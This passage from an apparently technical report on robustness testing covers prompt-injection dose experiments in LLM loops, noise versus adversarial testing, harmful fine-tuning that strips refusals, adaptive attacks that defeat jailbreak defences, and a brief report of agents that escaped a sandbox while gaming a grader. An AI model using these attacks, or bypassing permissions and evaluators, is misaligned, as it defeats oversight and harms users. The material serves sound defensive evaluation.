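Three statistical methods gave estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens for the dose at which half of the runs switch, so about 40 tokens, or 30 English words. This dose is small mostly because of the floor, so it doesn't show that the loop is very fragile. With 35 percent of runs switching at a dose of zero, the injection has to add only 15 points to reach half, and a loop with a floor of 50 percent would reach half with no injection. Net switching (raw switching minus the floor) never reached 50 points, which would have required raw switching of 85 percent.

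Testing several doses also showed that the effect was levelling off, since doubling the injection from 200 to 400 tokens added only 5 points. In a loop where two model roles converse, switching fell slightly with dose, from 70 percent at 20 tokens of off-topic text to 58 percent at 400. Kaplanski calls this loop fragile at low doses, but much of the switching could be ordinary divergence, because the rate does not rise with dose and nobody subtracted a floor from it.

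The 40-token threshold has a wide 95 percent interval, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the estimate rests on only five families of text that behaved very differently. In a smaller pilot, the switching rate on philosophical texts rose from 10 percent at 20 tokens to 90 percent at 200, then fell to 50 percent at 400. On reflective texts it stayed between 30 and 40 percent throughout. Each rate comes from ten runs, so these figures are rough. Still, a tester who wants a threshold that holds for new material should add more kinds of text before adding more runs on the same kinds.

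### Runs that move and runs that stay moved

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the last step, 32 were still in the cluster they had jumped to, 24 had moved to a third, and 13 had returned. The rate of lasting departure was therefore 28 percent (56 of 200). Kaplanski's headline figure for this rate is about 36 percent, which cannot be right if only 34.5 percent of the runs jumped. Both figures are below half.

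At this dose, 134 runs showed raw switching, so at least 65 ended differently from their controls without a visible jump at the injection. A prompt-injection test that records only whether the ending differs would wrongly count all of these as successful attacks. One that records only the immediate reaction would instead wrongly count the 13 runs that recovered.

The rate of persistent escape also depends on how finely the tester divides the end states. Under the stricter version, it was 10 percent with 4 clusters, 16 percent with 12, and 39.5 percent with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Judging only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters gave 27 percent. All four rates support the conclusion that escape stays below 50 percent, but a claim that it stays below 20 percent would pass or fail depending on the clustering, so the tester has to choose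 the definition before seeing the results.

Kaplanski then let the loop keep its full history and extended the doses to 3,000 tokens, with 200 runs per dose up to 400 tokens and 100 above that.

| Injection (tokens) | Jumped at injection | Lasting departure | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
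| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With full history, lasting departure crosses 50 percent at injections of about 400 tokens. The counts at that length do not fit the proposed explanation, which is that the loop limited to 12,000 characters drops the injected text 10 to 15 steps after it arrives and the model then drifts back to its usual pattern. If so, equally many runs should jump in both loops, and more should return in the limited one. But 34.5 percent of runs jumped with limited memory and 68 percent with full history, although the transcript and injection together came to about 11,600 characters at that point, so the limit had not yet removed anything. Of the runs that jumped, 81 percent ended outside their original cluster with limited memory and 78 percent with full history.

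All of the difference at this dose therefore arose before the two memory rules could have had different effects. Kaplanski appears to have fitted the clusters separately in each experiment, which is the most likely cause of the difference. Forgetting may well matter for larger injections, but the limited loop was never tested above 400 tokens. A comparison of two memory rules should score both loops with the same set of clusters and check that the loops agree up to the step where the rules begin to differ.

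### The dip at 2,000 tokens

Under the stricter version, escape fell from 51 percent at 1,500 tokens to 32 percent at 2,000 and then rose to 41 percent. A developer might conclude that very large injections are safer than medium ones. Kaplanski first suspected that the injected material caused the dip, since the longer injections joined several unrelated outputs. But repeating a single output to the same lengths gave almost the same dip, with 44, 32 and 40 percent.

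The timing of the measurement explained more of the dip. Immediately after a large injection, the last 4,000 characters are mostly injected text, so the "new state" is the cluster of the injection rather than of the model's own writing. Recording the new state three steps later cut the dip roughly in half. Kaplanski also continued the runs from step 29 to step 79 and scored them with the original clusters. The dip, measured against the average of the two neighbouring doses, shrank by 73 percent, from 14.3 points to 3.9. Most of the change came from the 2,000-token runs, which rose from 31 to 46 percent, although Kaplanski writes that this dose did not catch up with the others.

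The interval at step 79 runs from a 15.8-point dip to a 6.8-point rise, so it includes both zero and the original dip. Kaplanski designed this analysis after seeing the dip, and presents it as a guide for later replication. It is still a good reason to measure persistence at several horizons and to distrust a conclusion that changes between them.

A tester who varies the moment of injection also needs to control follow-up time. In the conversation loop, switching was 78 percent after an injection at step 15 and 52 percent after one at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this drop as the loop hardening with age, but the later runs had only four steps left to react. Giving every run the same number of steps after its injection would separate the effect of age from that of follow-up time.

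### Overwriting a loop's state

Loops that replace their text at every step looked far more fragile than loops that append to it. One replacement loop repeatedly paraphrased its latest text, and another summarised it and then stated the opposite. In the pilots, every kind of injection, even random words, switched 94 to 100 percent of runs.

The method of injection guarantees most of this. If the injected text replaces the model's output, and the next step receives only that output, the injection becomes the new starting text. Kaplanski therefore added a second condition, called insert, in which the model sees the injected text while it writes one output, but only that output is passed to the next step. The injection can then have a lasting effect only through what the model wrote after reading it.

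| Loop | Overwrite, 80 tokens | Insert, 80 tokens | Overwrite, 200 tokens | Insert, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continue | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

Switching in the replace loops fell to between 12 and 32 percent. These loops have no separate baseline, so it is unclear whether the inserted text had any effect. Switching dropped from 32 to 18 percent at the larger dose, whereas a dose response would be an increase. Each rate comes from only 50 runs, so the drop could be chance.

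The overwrite figures still matter if someone can write to the state. Suppose the coding agent condenses its history into a summary after each task and keeps nothing else. An attacker who can edit the summary is in the overwrite condition, and protecting the file will help more than using a more resistant model. But an attacker who can only place text on a web page is in the insert condition, and the outcome depends on whether the model copies the false claim into its next summary. A test report on such an agent should state which condition the tester used.

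### How far these results extend

The figures above all come from the July 2024 version of gpt-4o-mini, a small and old model by the standards of late 2026. Kaplanski repeated part of the work on gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. Six qualitative findings held, including that a plausible continuation switches more append loops than random words do (38 against 18 percent). The repeat did not cover the floor, the 40-token threshold, persistent escape, the insert condition or any model from another company.

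The loops do not modify themselves, and each run received only one injection. A small, constant disturbance, like those that destabilised adaptive controllers, might take far more than 79 steps to have a visible effect.

The clusters are even less direct evidence for a claim that a system's safety is stable. In the append loop they mostly separate styles, such as sentimental stories from policy prose. A run can change style harmlessly, and a coding agent can begin to bypass permissions without changing the general meaning of its transcript. Kaplanski also makes this point and suggests that people who test agents replace the clusters with observations such as files touched, tests passed or policies violated. The three-run comparison works just as well with these observations.

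### Other loops that settle

An attractor is a pattern that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a simple attractor in repeated paraphrasing. Eight models each rewrote texts for 15 rounds, and the wording soon began to alternate, so that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance from 0 to 1 by counting the character edits needed to turn one version into the other. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. For comparison, a single paraphrase scores about 0.32 against its source.

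The cycle persisted through random changes of prompt, switches between models, and higher sampling randomness. Wang and colleagues also changed 5 percent of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. The edits themselves probably account for some of this fall, since they add to the measured difference even if the model behaves as before. The main setup also favours repetition, because the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

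When a loop alternates between two wordings, an injection that delays it by one round can leave the perturbed run and its control in the same cycle but on different wordings at the final step. Comparing only the final outputs wrongly counts this as a switch. Comparing the last two outputs of each run avoids the error.

Kaplanski's paraphrase loop showed the same two-step oscillation. But *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its loops either converged on one region of meaning or kept wandering, and none oscillated. Both the prompts and the measurements differed. A loop that alternates between two wordings of one sentence can stay inside a single cluster of meaning, so an oscillation that is obvious when comparing characters may not show up when comparing clusters.

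Conversations between models also seem to settle. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the final responses tended to fall in a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the first model's own spread, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But that average distance includes the spread of both models, so the score is always above 1. Two samples from the same model would score about 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that. Repeating selected debates with three random seeds gave better evidence, because the runs ended in comparable regions.

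When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Testing an agent alone may therefore not predict how it behaves with another agent, which perturbs it in every round.

Ko and Geiping also recount a 2025 finding by Anthropic that more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into symbolic exchanges. If 90 percent of unperturbed runs share an end state, two runs chosen at random will end differently at most 19 percent of the time. This low baseline rate makes the effect of a perturbation easier to detect.

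### How many runs to compare

A tester with $n$ starting texts and three runs from each needs to count only two kinds of result. Let $b$ be the number of starts from which Z differs from A but B does not, and $c$ the number from which B differs from A but Z does not. The other starts cancel out. Then

$$\text{net} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\text{net}^2\right)}.$$

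Suppose 200 starts give $b = 74$ and $c = 10$. Net switching is 32 points and the standard error is 4.0, so the 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 24 to 40 points.

Before the experiment, $b$ and $c$ are unknown, but rough guesses for raw switching $r$ and the floor $f$ are enough for planning. To get an interval of plus or minus $h$, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{3.84\,\big[r(1-r)+f(1-f)\big]}{h^2}$$

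starting texts. This treats the two disagreements as independent. They share run A, which usually makes the real interval somewhat narrower, as in the example. With $r = 0.67$ and $f = 0.35$, a precision of 10 points takes 173 starts, or 519 runs, and a precision of 5 points takes 690 starts. A tester with no idea of the rates can set the bracket to its maximum of 0.5, which gives 193 starts for 10 points. With only 20 starts, the interval is about 30 points wide on each side. A developer who finds no net effect in such a test has not excluded one nearly as large as Kaplanski's.

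The formula also assumes that the starts are independent. If $m$ of them come from each family of text, and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.05, 200 starts in five families of 40 are equivalent to about 68 independent starts, and the precision worsens from 9 points to 16. If the same 200 starts are spread over 40 families of five, the precision is about 10 points.

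Counting the same run several times makes the interval too narrow. Kaplanski gives the floor as 34.7 percent, with an interval of 31.0 to 38.6 percent, based on 600 pairs of control runs. But four control runs from each of 50 texts make only 300 different pairs, so the calculation seems to count each pair twice. With 300 pairs, the interval widens to between 29.5 and 40.2 percent, which is still slightly too narrow because the pairs share runs.

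For a safety property, the tester can compare failure rates directly. If the coding agent bypasses a permission in 4 of 200 unperturbed runs and 12 of 200 perturbed ones, the difference is 4 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 7.8. This is barely enough to show that the perturbation does harm, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. If neither group contains a violation, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, so the tester needs the separate bounds for tests with no failures.

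## What random noise shows and what an adversary shows

A noise test shows how often a typical disturbance causes failure, while an adversarial test looks for any disturbance within the limit that does. The same system can pass one and fail the other. If $\delta$ is a perturbation, $|\delta|$ its size and $D$ the distribution from which the tester draws it, the two quantities are

$$p = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[\text{the property fails under } \delta\big], \qquad M = \min\big\{|\delta| : \text{the property fails under } \delta\big\}.$$

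Noise tests estimate the failure rate $p$, and adversarial tests look for the margin $M$. The failure rate can be close to zero even when the margin is far below the permitted size, because harmful perturbations may make up a tiny share of the permitted ones.

### A score with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system computes a score $s = w \cdot x$ from 10,000 numbers, $w$ has length 1, and the property fails if the score drops by 1. The worst shift of length 1 points directly against $w$ and lowers the score by 1, so the margin is 1. A random shift of length 1 has no preferred direction, so on average its squared length is spread evenly over 10,000 perpendicular directions, one of which is $w$. The squared change in the score therefore averages 1/10,000, and the typical change is 1/100.

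| Length of random shift, in multiples of the margin | Share of random shifts that cause failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in $10^{23}$ |
| 20 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 43 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 16 percent |

A tester who applied noise twenty times as long as the margin, and repeated the test a million times, would probably see no failures.

The gap between the random and worst-case shifts needed to change a classifier's answer grows with the number of dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation, with failures allowed in 1 percent of cases. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved more generally that with $d$ inputs, the random shift needed is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the worst-case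 shift, as long as the boundary between the classes does not curve too sharply. If the search for the worst shift is limited to $k$ randomly chosen dimensions, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$. With 10,000 inputs, searching 1 percent of the dimensions reduces the factor from 100 to 10.

The choice of replacement words matters in a similar way for text, even though text has no continuous directions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares replacing tokens at random with replacing tokens at the same positions using HotFlip, an attack that chooses replacements using the model's gradients. In every reported comparison, HotFlip raised the models' prediction error and changed their output more than random replacement did, across six models and with 5 or 30 percent of the tokens replaced.

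### Random noise and fine-tuning in model weights

A language model has billions of weights, so the gap between random and worst-case changes can be enormous. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate the damage that a small change does to one skill, such as refusing harmful requests. Let $F$ be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's answers. For a change of length $\eta$ to a model with $n$ weights, the damage is approximately

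$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F) \;\text{ on average over random directions}, \qquad \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(F) \;\text{ in the worst direction}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities of all directions, and $\lambda_{\max}(F)$ is the largest. If refusal depended equally on 1,000 of 8 billion directions and not at all on the rest, a random change would on average do one eight-millionth as much damage as the worst change of the same length.

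The experiments in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are consistent with this. The researchers moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions, by up to half the size of each layer's weights. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance, beyond which refusals collapsed abruptly. The researchers called the region where refusals held the safety basin. By contrast, fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests from 0.2 to 85.2 percent, and Vicuna's from 2.5 to 89.2 percent. Compliance stayed close to zero after fine-tuning on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples.

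They describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of the basin. This can mislead, because a radius measured along random directions doesn't apply to fine-tuning. As they point out, the path of fine-tuning lies in very few dimensions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. The basin's edge may be much closer along that path.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compare changes to a model's weights, including the size of each change. They altered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and on general knowledge. They made the targeted edit with RMU, a method for making a model forget chosen material.

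| Change to the weights | Length of change | Hazardous knowledge, correct | General knowledge, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Random noise | 202 | 58.2% | 77.8% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Targeted edit | 26 | 47.9% | 78.2% |

The edit had five times the effect of the larger noise on hazardous knowledge, though it was only about one fifteenth as long, and it hardly affected general knowledge. It was probably not the most damaging edit of its size, so the true gap may be wider. The edit was itself fragile, since brief fine-tuning on data without the forgotten material brought the hazardous-knowledge score back up to 55.2 percent.

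Another way to find a sensitive direction is to record which way harmful training moves the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 2 in *AsFT*, and found that small movements in that direction stopped it from refusing harmful requests. The model stayed safe under much larger movements along the line from the unaligned model to the aligned one. They also conclude that movements perpendicular to this line are generally dangerous, which is too broad. Nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the line, and Peng and colleagues found random directions safe over a considerable distance, so the danger must lie in particular perpendicular directions.

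Peng and colleagues summarise a model's safety with a score averaged over three random directions, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages the same score over 100. The larger sample makes the average more precise but is still very unlikely to include a rare, dangerous direction. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same score to infer robustness to both "parameter noise and adaptation". The score supports only the claim about noise, because adaptation does not move the weights at random.

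Random noise can also do harm. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 10.7 to 16.7 percent. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 20.8, so the noise had damaged its general ability too. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision, a routine way to save memory, harmed safety more than the noise did and general ability much less, raising the success rate of harmful requests to 21.0 percent but perplexity only to 9.0. Rounding errors depend on the weights, so random noise may be a poor stand-in for them. A developer who plans to compress a model should test the compressed version.

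Peng and colleagues had found a flat region for this model. They measured safety by looking for refusal phrases in answers to 80 requests, whereas Liu and colleagues used a trained classifier, a different set of requests and a different way of scaling the noise. Some of the flatness may therefore come from Peng and colleagues' coarse measurement.

### Searches that miss the failure

An adversarial test can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it. If a tester finds 25 words that make the coding agent bypass permissions, the margin is at most 25 words, whatever later tests show. If the tester finds nothing up to 40 words, the margin could still be 5. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a search along one random line would typically put the margin at 100 times its true value, a search over 100 dimensions at 10 times, and a search over 2,500 dimensions at twice. A less thorough search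 can therefore make a system look more robust. A lower limit on the margin requires a certificate, for example from randomised smoothing, which derives a guarantee from many noisy evaluations.

A search can also fail because it has no direction to follow. Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would alter the output. If the network rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the attack stops even though a harmful input may be close by. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking gradients in some way. Attacks designed to get around the masking could defeat such defences. Researchers then adopted a checklist of five warning signs of masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False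 Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the checklist misses some cases. Defences that add random noise to the network were a common source of masking.

The coding agent's test suite could hide its weaknesses in a similar way. If the suite reports only "pass" or "fail", a search program has no measure of whether one misleading sentence came closer than another to causing a violation. If the suite also recorded how many steps the agent took towards a bypass, the program could use that count to choose which sentences to refine.

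Thorough searches over long horizons take a lot of compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known automated attack sends about 256,000 queries to a model to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. If each query to the coding agent required 50 rounds of self-modification, the same search would take 12.8 million rounds. Most testers will have to run much smaller searches. They can measure the strength of their search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent and checking whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted weakness, finding nothing in the original agent provides little reassurance.

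### Defences that passed fixed attacks

Developers of language models have often used lists of old attacks to test defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

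Two of the defences change the prompt to make the model focus more on the user's own request. On a standard benchmark, as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded against them, compared with more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. An online competition with over 500 participants produced another 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

These figures are for attacks that had been tuned, so they do not show how often ordinary use would cause a failure. Readers also cannot use them to rank the defences, because the researchers chose a different attack for each one and used several benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for security. A stability claim should state the search budget, so that readers can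 compare it with the search that an attacker, or the system's own updates, could carry out.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning have had similar problems. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the layers where they could restore a damaged model's refusals. They then froze every layer up to that depth in six models and trained the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B had refused at least 92 percent of harmful requests before this training and refused at most 1 percent afterwards. The other five models also refused almost none, although a separate classifier rated fewer of the answers unsafe than without the freeze.

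Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that removes the two largest components of the weight change after training. It restored refusals to between 76 and 100 percent on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the repair restored only 35 percent of the original refusal rate when the attack trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, although the longer training was not designed to evade the repair. An attack designed to evade it reduced refusals to zero. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models and found that defences built in during alignment training were largely unsuccessful.

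### When the worst case is realistic

Nobody aims a corrupted file or a lost message at a system's weakest point. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that finding worst-case perturbations requires full knowledge of the model, which an attacker may not have. A test that almost every system fails also does little to help a developer choose between systems.

The freezing experiment partly supports this objection. With layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its refusals after training on five or ten harmful examples. It also refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests when 5 percent of a larger training set was harmful, but only 8 to 14 percent when the share was 15 percent. Freezing would therefore help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone who could choose how much of the data is harmful.

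The objection is weaker for a self-modifying system, because such a system runs its own search. The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used propose candidates, keep the best and build on them, and a self-modifying system does the same with its updates. A blind spot in its evaluator can therefore lead it to harmful edits that nobody intended.

Suppose that one in 10,000 proposed edits to the coding agent's instructions recommends bypassing permissions, and that the test suite scores such edits above all edits that don't. A noise test with 200 random edits has a 98 percent chance of including none of them. If the agent considers 50 edits in each of 200 rounds, it has a 63 percent chance of encountering at least one. That edit is then selected because of its high score, and later versions inherit it.

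Selection can also do damage when no single proposal is very harmful. In the earlier example of a score with 10,000 inputs, if the system accepts 1,600 random changes of length 1, the score typically moves by 0.4. If the system instead generates 100 random changes each round and keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the harmful direction, because its evaluator wrongly rates this movement as progress, the score moves by about 0.025 a round and by 40 over 1,600 rounds. The overall path is then at about 45 degrees to the worst possible direction, whereas a single random change would be at nearly 90. This example assumes that the evaluator rewards exactly the movement that does harm. If the evaluator's error matched the harmful direction less closely, the damage would be slower.

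Ordinary training can head towards sensitive directions even without an evaluator that rewards harm. Springer and colleagues introduced their result on random changes mainly to explain why it gives false comfort. Let $\theta(t)$ be the weights after training for a time $t$, $\theta^*$ the starting weights and $g$ the gradient that drives the training. Early on,

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

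The first term may point away from the directions that refusal depends on. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the second term can bend the path towards those directions. Movement along them then grows with $t^2$ and the damage with $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16. In experiments on two small models, every fine-tuning dataset increased harmful answers, including those made up of ordinary instructions and mathematics problems. The researchers confirmed that the sensitive directions are few, but measuring the bending took too much computation, so the fourth-power law depends on an assumption they did not test directly.

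There is little direct evidence of a system working against its own evaluator. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) cites an OpenAI report about agents that escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test while reasoning about how to satisfy the grader. This is a second-hand account of behaviour within a test, and it does not show an evaluator selecting harmful updates over many rounds. In the paper's own experiments, language models could identify which of two kinds of disturbance the researchers had applied to their internal activations, so a system might be able to tell that a noise test is under way. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model might not notice unprompted or behave differently if it did.

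The average case is the right standard when disturbances are unrelated to the system's weak points, as random hardware faults, lost messages and accidental contamination often are. Even then, a low failure rate matters if the system runs often, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million runs. The worst case is the right standard when an attacker can try repeatedly, or when the system selects its own updates using an evaluator that may have blind spots. It is also the safer standard when a single failure would be irreversible. Fine-tuning and compression fall between the two standards because they are neither random nor malicious. Developers should test these operations directly instead of substituting noise for them.

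### What each pair of results supports

| Noise test | Adversarial search | What the tester can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Failures are rare under the stated noise, and a search of stated strength found none within the limit | Whether a stronger search would find one |
| Pass | Fail | Failures are rare under the stated noise, but the margin is no larger than the failure found | How likely an attacker or an update is to produce that failure |
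| Fail | Pass | The property fails too often under the stated noise | Whether the search was too weak or the noise exceeded its limit |
| Fail | Fail | The claim is false for both kinds of disturbance at the sizes tested | Whether a claim with smaller limits would hold |

When a system fails the noise test but passes the adversarial search, the tester should check whether the noise stayed within the search's limit. If it did, the search missed failures it should have found, and the tester should discard its result. But the noise may have been larger than it appeared. Independent noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each of 10,000 inputs has a total length of about 1, which would exceed an adversarial limit of 0.3. Robustness to perturbations of one size may not extend to another. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, found that training networks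 against worst-case changes to their weights gave the best results under small random noise but poor results under large noise.

More often, a system passes under noise and fails under search. Its developer can still claim stability under accidental disturbances, provided that the developer explicitly limits the claim to them and nothing in the system can search for the failure. For the coding agent, that would mean preventing outsiders from writing to the instruction file and checking every proposed edit for permission bypasses with a test that isn't used in selection. If the agent can edit that test, or if its developers keep revising the agent until it passes, the test becomes part of the search and the claim no longer holds.

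## What passed tests say about perturbations that were not tried

Suppose that a tester puts the coding agent through 300 runs, each with a randomly chosen perturbation, and the agent never bypasses a permission. The developer then announces that the agent is stable. This may be true, but it follows from the test record only with four further premises:

1. The tests sample the disturbances that will occur.
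2. The tester would have noticed a failure.
3. Each run lasted long enough for a failure to appear.
4. The version that the tester examined is the version that runs.

Even if all four hold, 300 clean runs only put an upper limit on the failure rate and do not show that it is zero.

### The limit from a test without failures

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

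$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 tests the limit is about 1 percent, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for drug trials in which no patient suffered the suspected harm. The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

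Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to AI safety benchmarks. If a model responds safely to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57 percent. But a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would still have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. A lower standard of confidence requires fewer tests, and *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, needs only about 45 clean runs to put the failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

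The formula requires independent tests, and testers of self-modifying systems can easily overcount them. A run of 50 rounds is one test, because each round starts from the state the previous round left. Kaur makes the same point about an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on earlier answers.

Tests written from shared templates overlap too. Suppose the 300 tests come from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The correction used for families of starting texts reduces these to the equivalent of 88 independent tests, which gives a limit of about 3.3 percent. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate. A beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between templates, gives a limit of about 2.0 percent. If all variants of a template gave the same result, the tester would have only 12 independent tests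 and a limit of 22 percent.

### Objections to the four premises

The premise about sampling is usually the weakest. Suppose the agent bypasses a permission whenever it reads a build log containing a rejected request. If one test page in 10,000 contains such a log, there is a 97 percent chance that 300 tests will include none. If 30 percent of the pages at a customer's site contain one, the agent fails there 30 percent of the time, even though the 1 percent limit is correct for the test pages. An attacker who knows about the weakness can supply such a log every time. Kaur shows that, without an assumption linking the tests to actual use, passing every test puts no upper limit on failures in use.

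The best approach is to draw tests from records of actual use and state how far use may differ from the tests. If no kind of disturbance is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the tests. With $k = 5$, the 1 percent limit becomes 5 percent. No such $k$ exists for an attacker, who can use a disturbance absent from the tests. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, though they may still resemble real attacks.

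A clean record can also mean that the tester missed the failures. If a monitor catches only half of the permission violations, the limit from 300 tests doubles to 2 percent. A tester who records only success or failure will also miss damage that does not change the result. When Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, disturbed tasks given to the model Hunyuan-3-High, its successful runs used 73 percent more tokens on average, because a few became extremely long. Testers can check a monitor by planting violations, just as they can check an adversarial search by planting a weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous behaviour but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

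The slow drift of adaptive controllers is the main reason to doubt that the tests ran for enough rounds. If the chance of failure were the same in every round, 300 clean runs of 50 rounds would limit it to about 0.02 percent per round, or about 10 percent over 500 rounds. But if each update makes the agent slightly less stable, the chance rises with age, and the first 50 rounds don't limit the chance of failure in later ones. Testers can run a few copies for longer than the intended period of use. Developers can also return the agent to a tested version before it runs for more rounds than were tested.

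A self-modifying agent may also change between the test and its release. The developer can freeze the tested version, record a digital fingerprint of its files and release only files that match. Each later update needs its own evidence. Freezing does not help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, so the tests also have to resemble real work.

### Coverage and simultaneous perturbations

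Coverage is the share of the relevant perturbations about which a set of tests supports a conclusion. Suppose that the tests cover a share $c$ of the disturbances that occur in use, and that the failure rate among these is at most $b$. The agent might fail under every disturbance that the tests leave out, so

$$\text{overall failure rate} \le c\,b + (1-c).$$

With 95 percent coverage and $b = 1$ percent, the overall limit is about 6.0 percent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kinds lowers $b$ to 0.1 percent but lowers the overall limit only to 5.1 percent. After the first few hundred tests, finding new kinds of disturbance is therefore more useful than repeating familiar ones.

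Nobody has the complete list of perturbations needed to calculate $c$. *AgentAssay* (2026) scores coverage for AI agents on five dimensions, including the share of intended language models that the tester tried. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a zero on one dimension makes the total zero. This discourages testers from neglecting a dimension, but a perturbation that nobody listed does not lower the score. Gong and colleagues observe that coverage of unknown failures is a fraction whose denominator cannot be observed.

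Even a short list of perturbations produces many combinations. Six entry points, five sizes and five durations make 150 single perturbations. Disturbing two different entry points at once gives $15 \times 25 \times 25 = 9{,}375$ pairs. If each entry point can be left alone or disturbed in any of 25 ways, there are about 309 million combinations. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred runs in every test condition to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1 percent. At 300 runs each, the pairs alone would take about 2.8 million runs.

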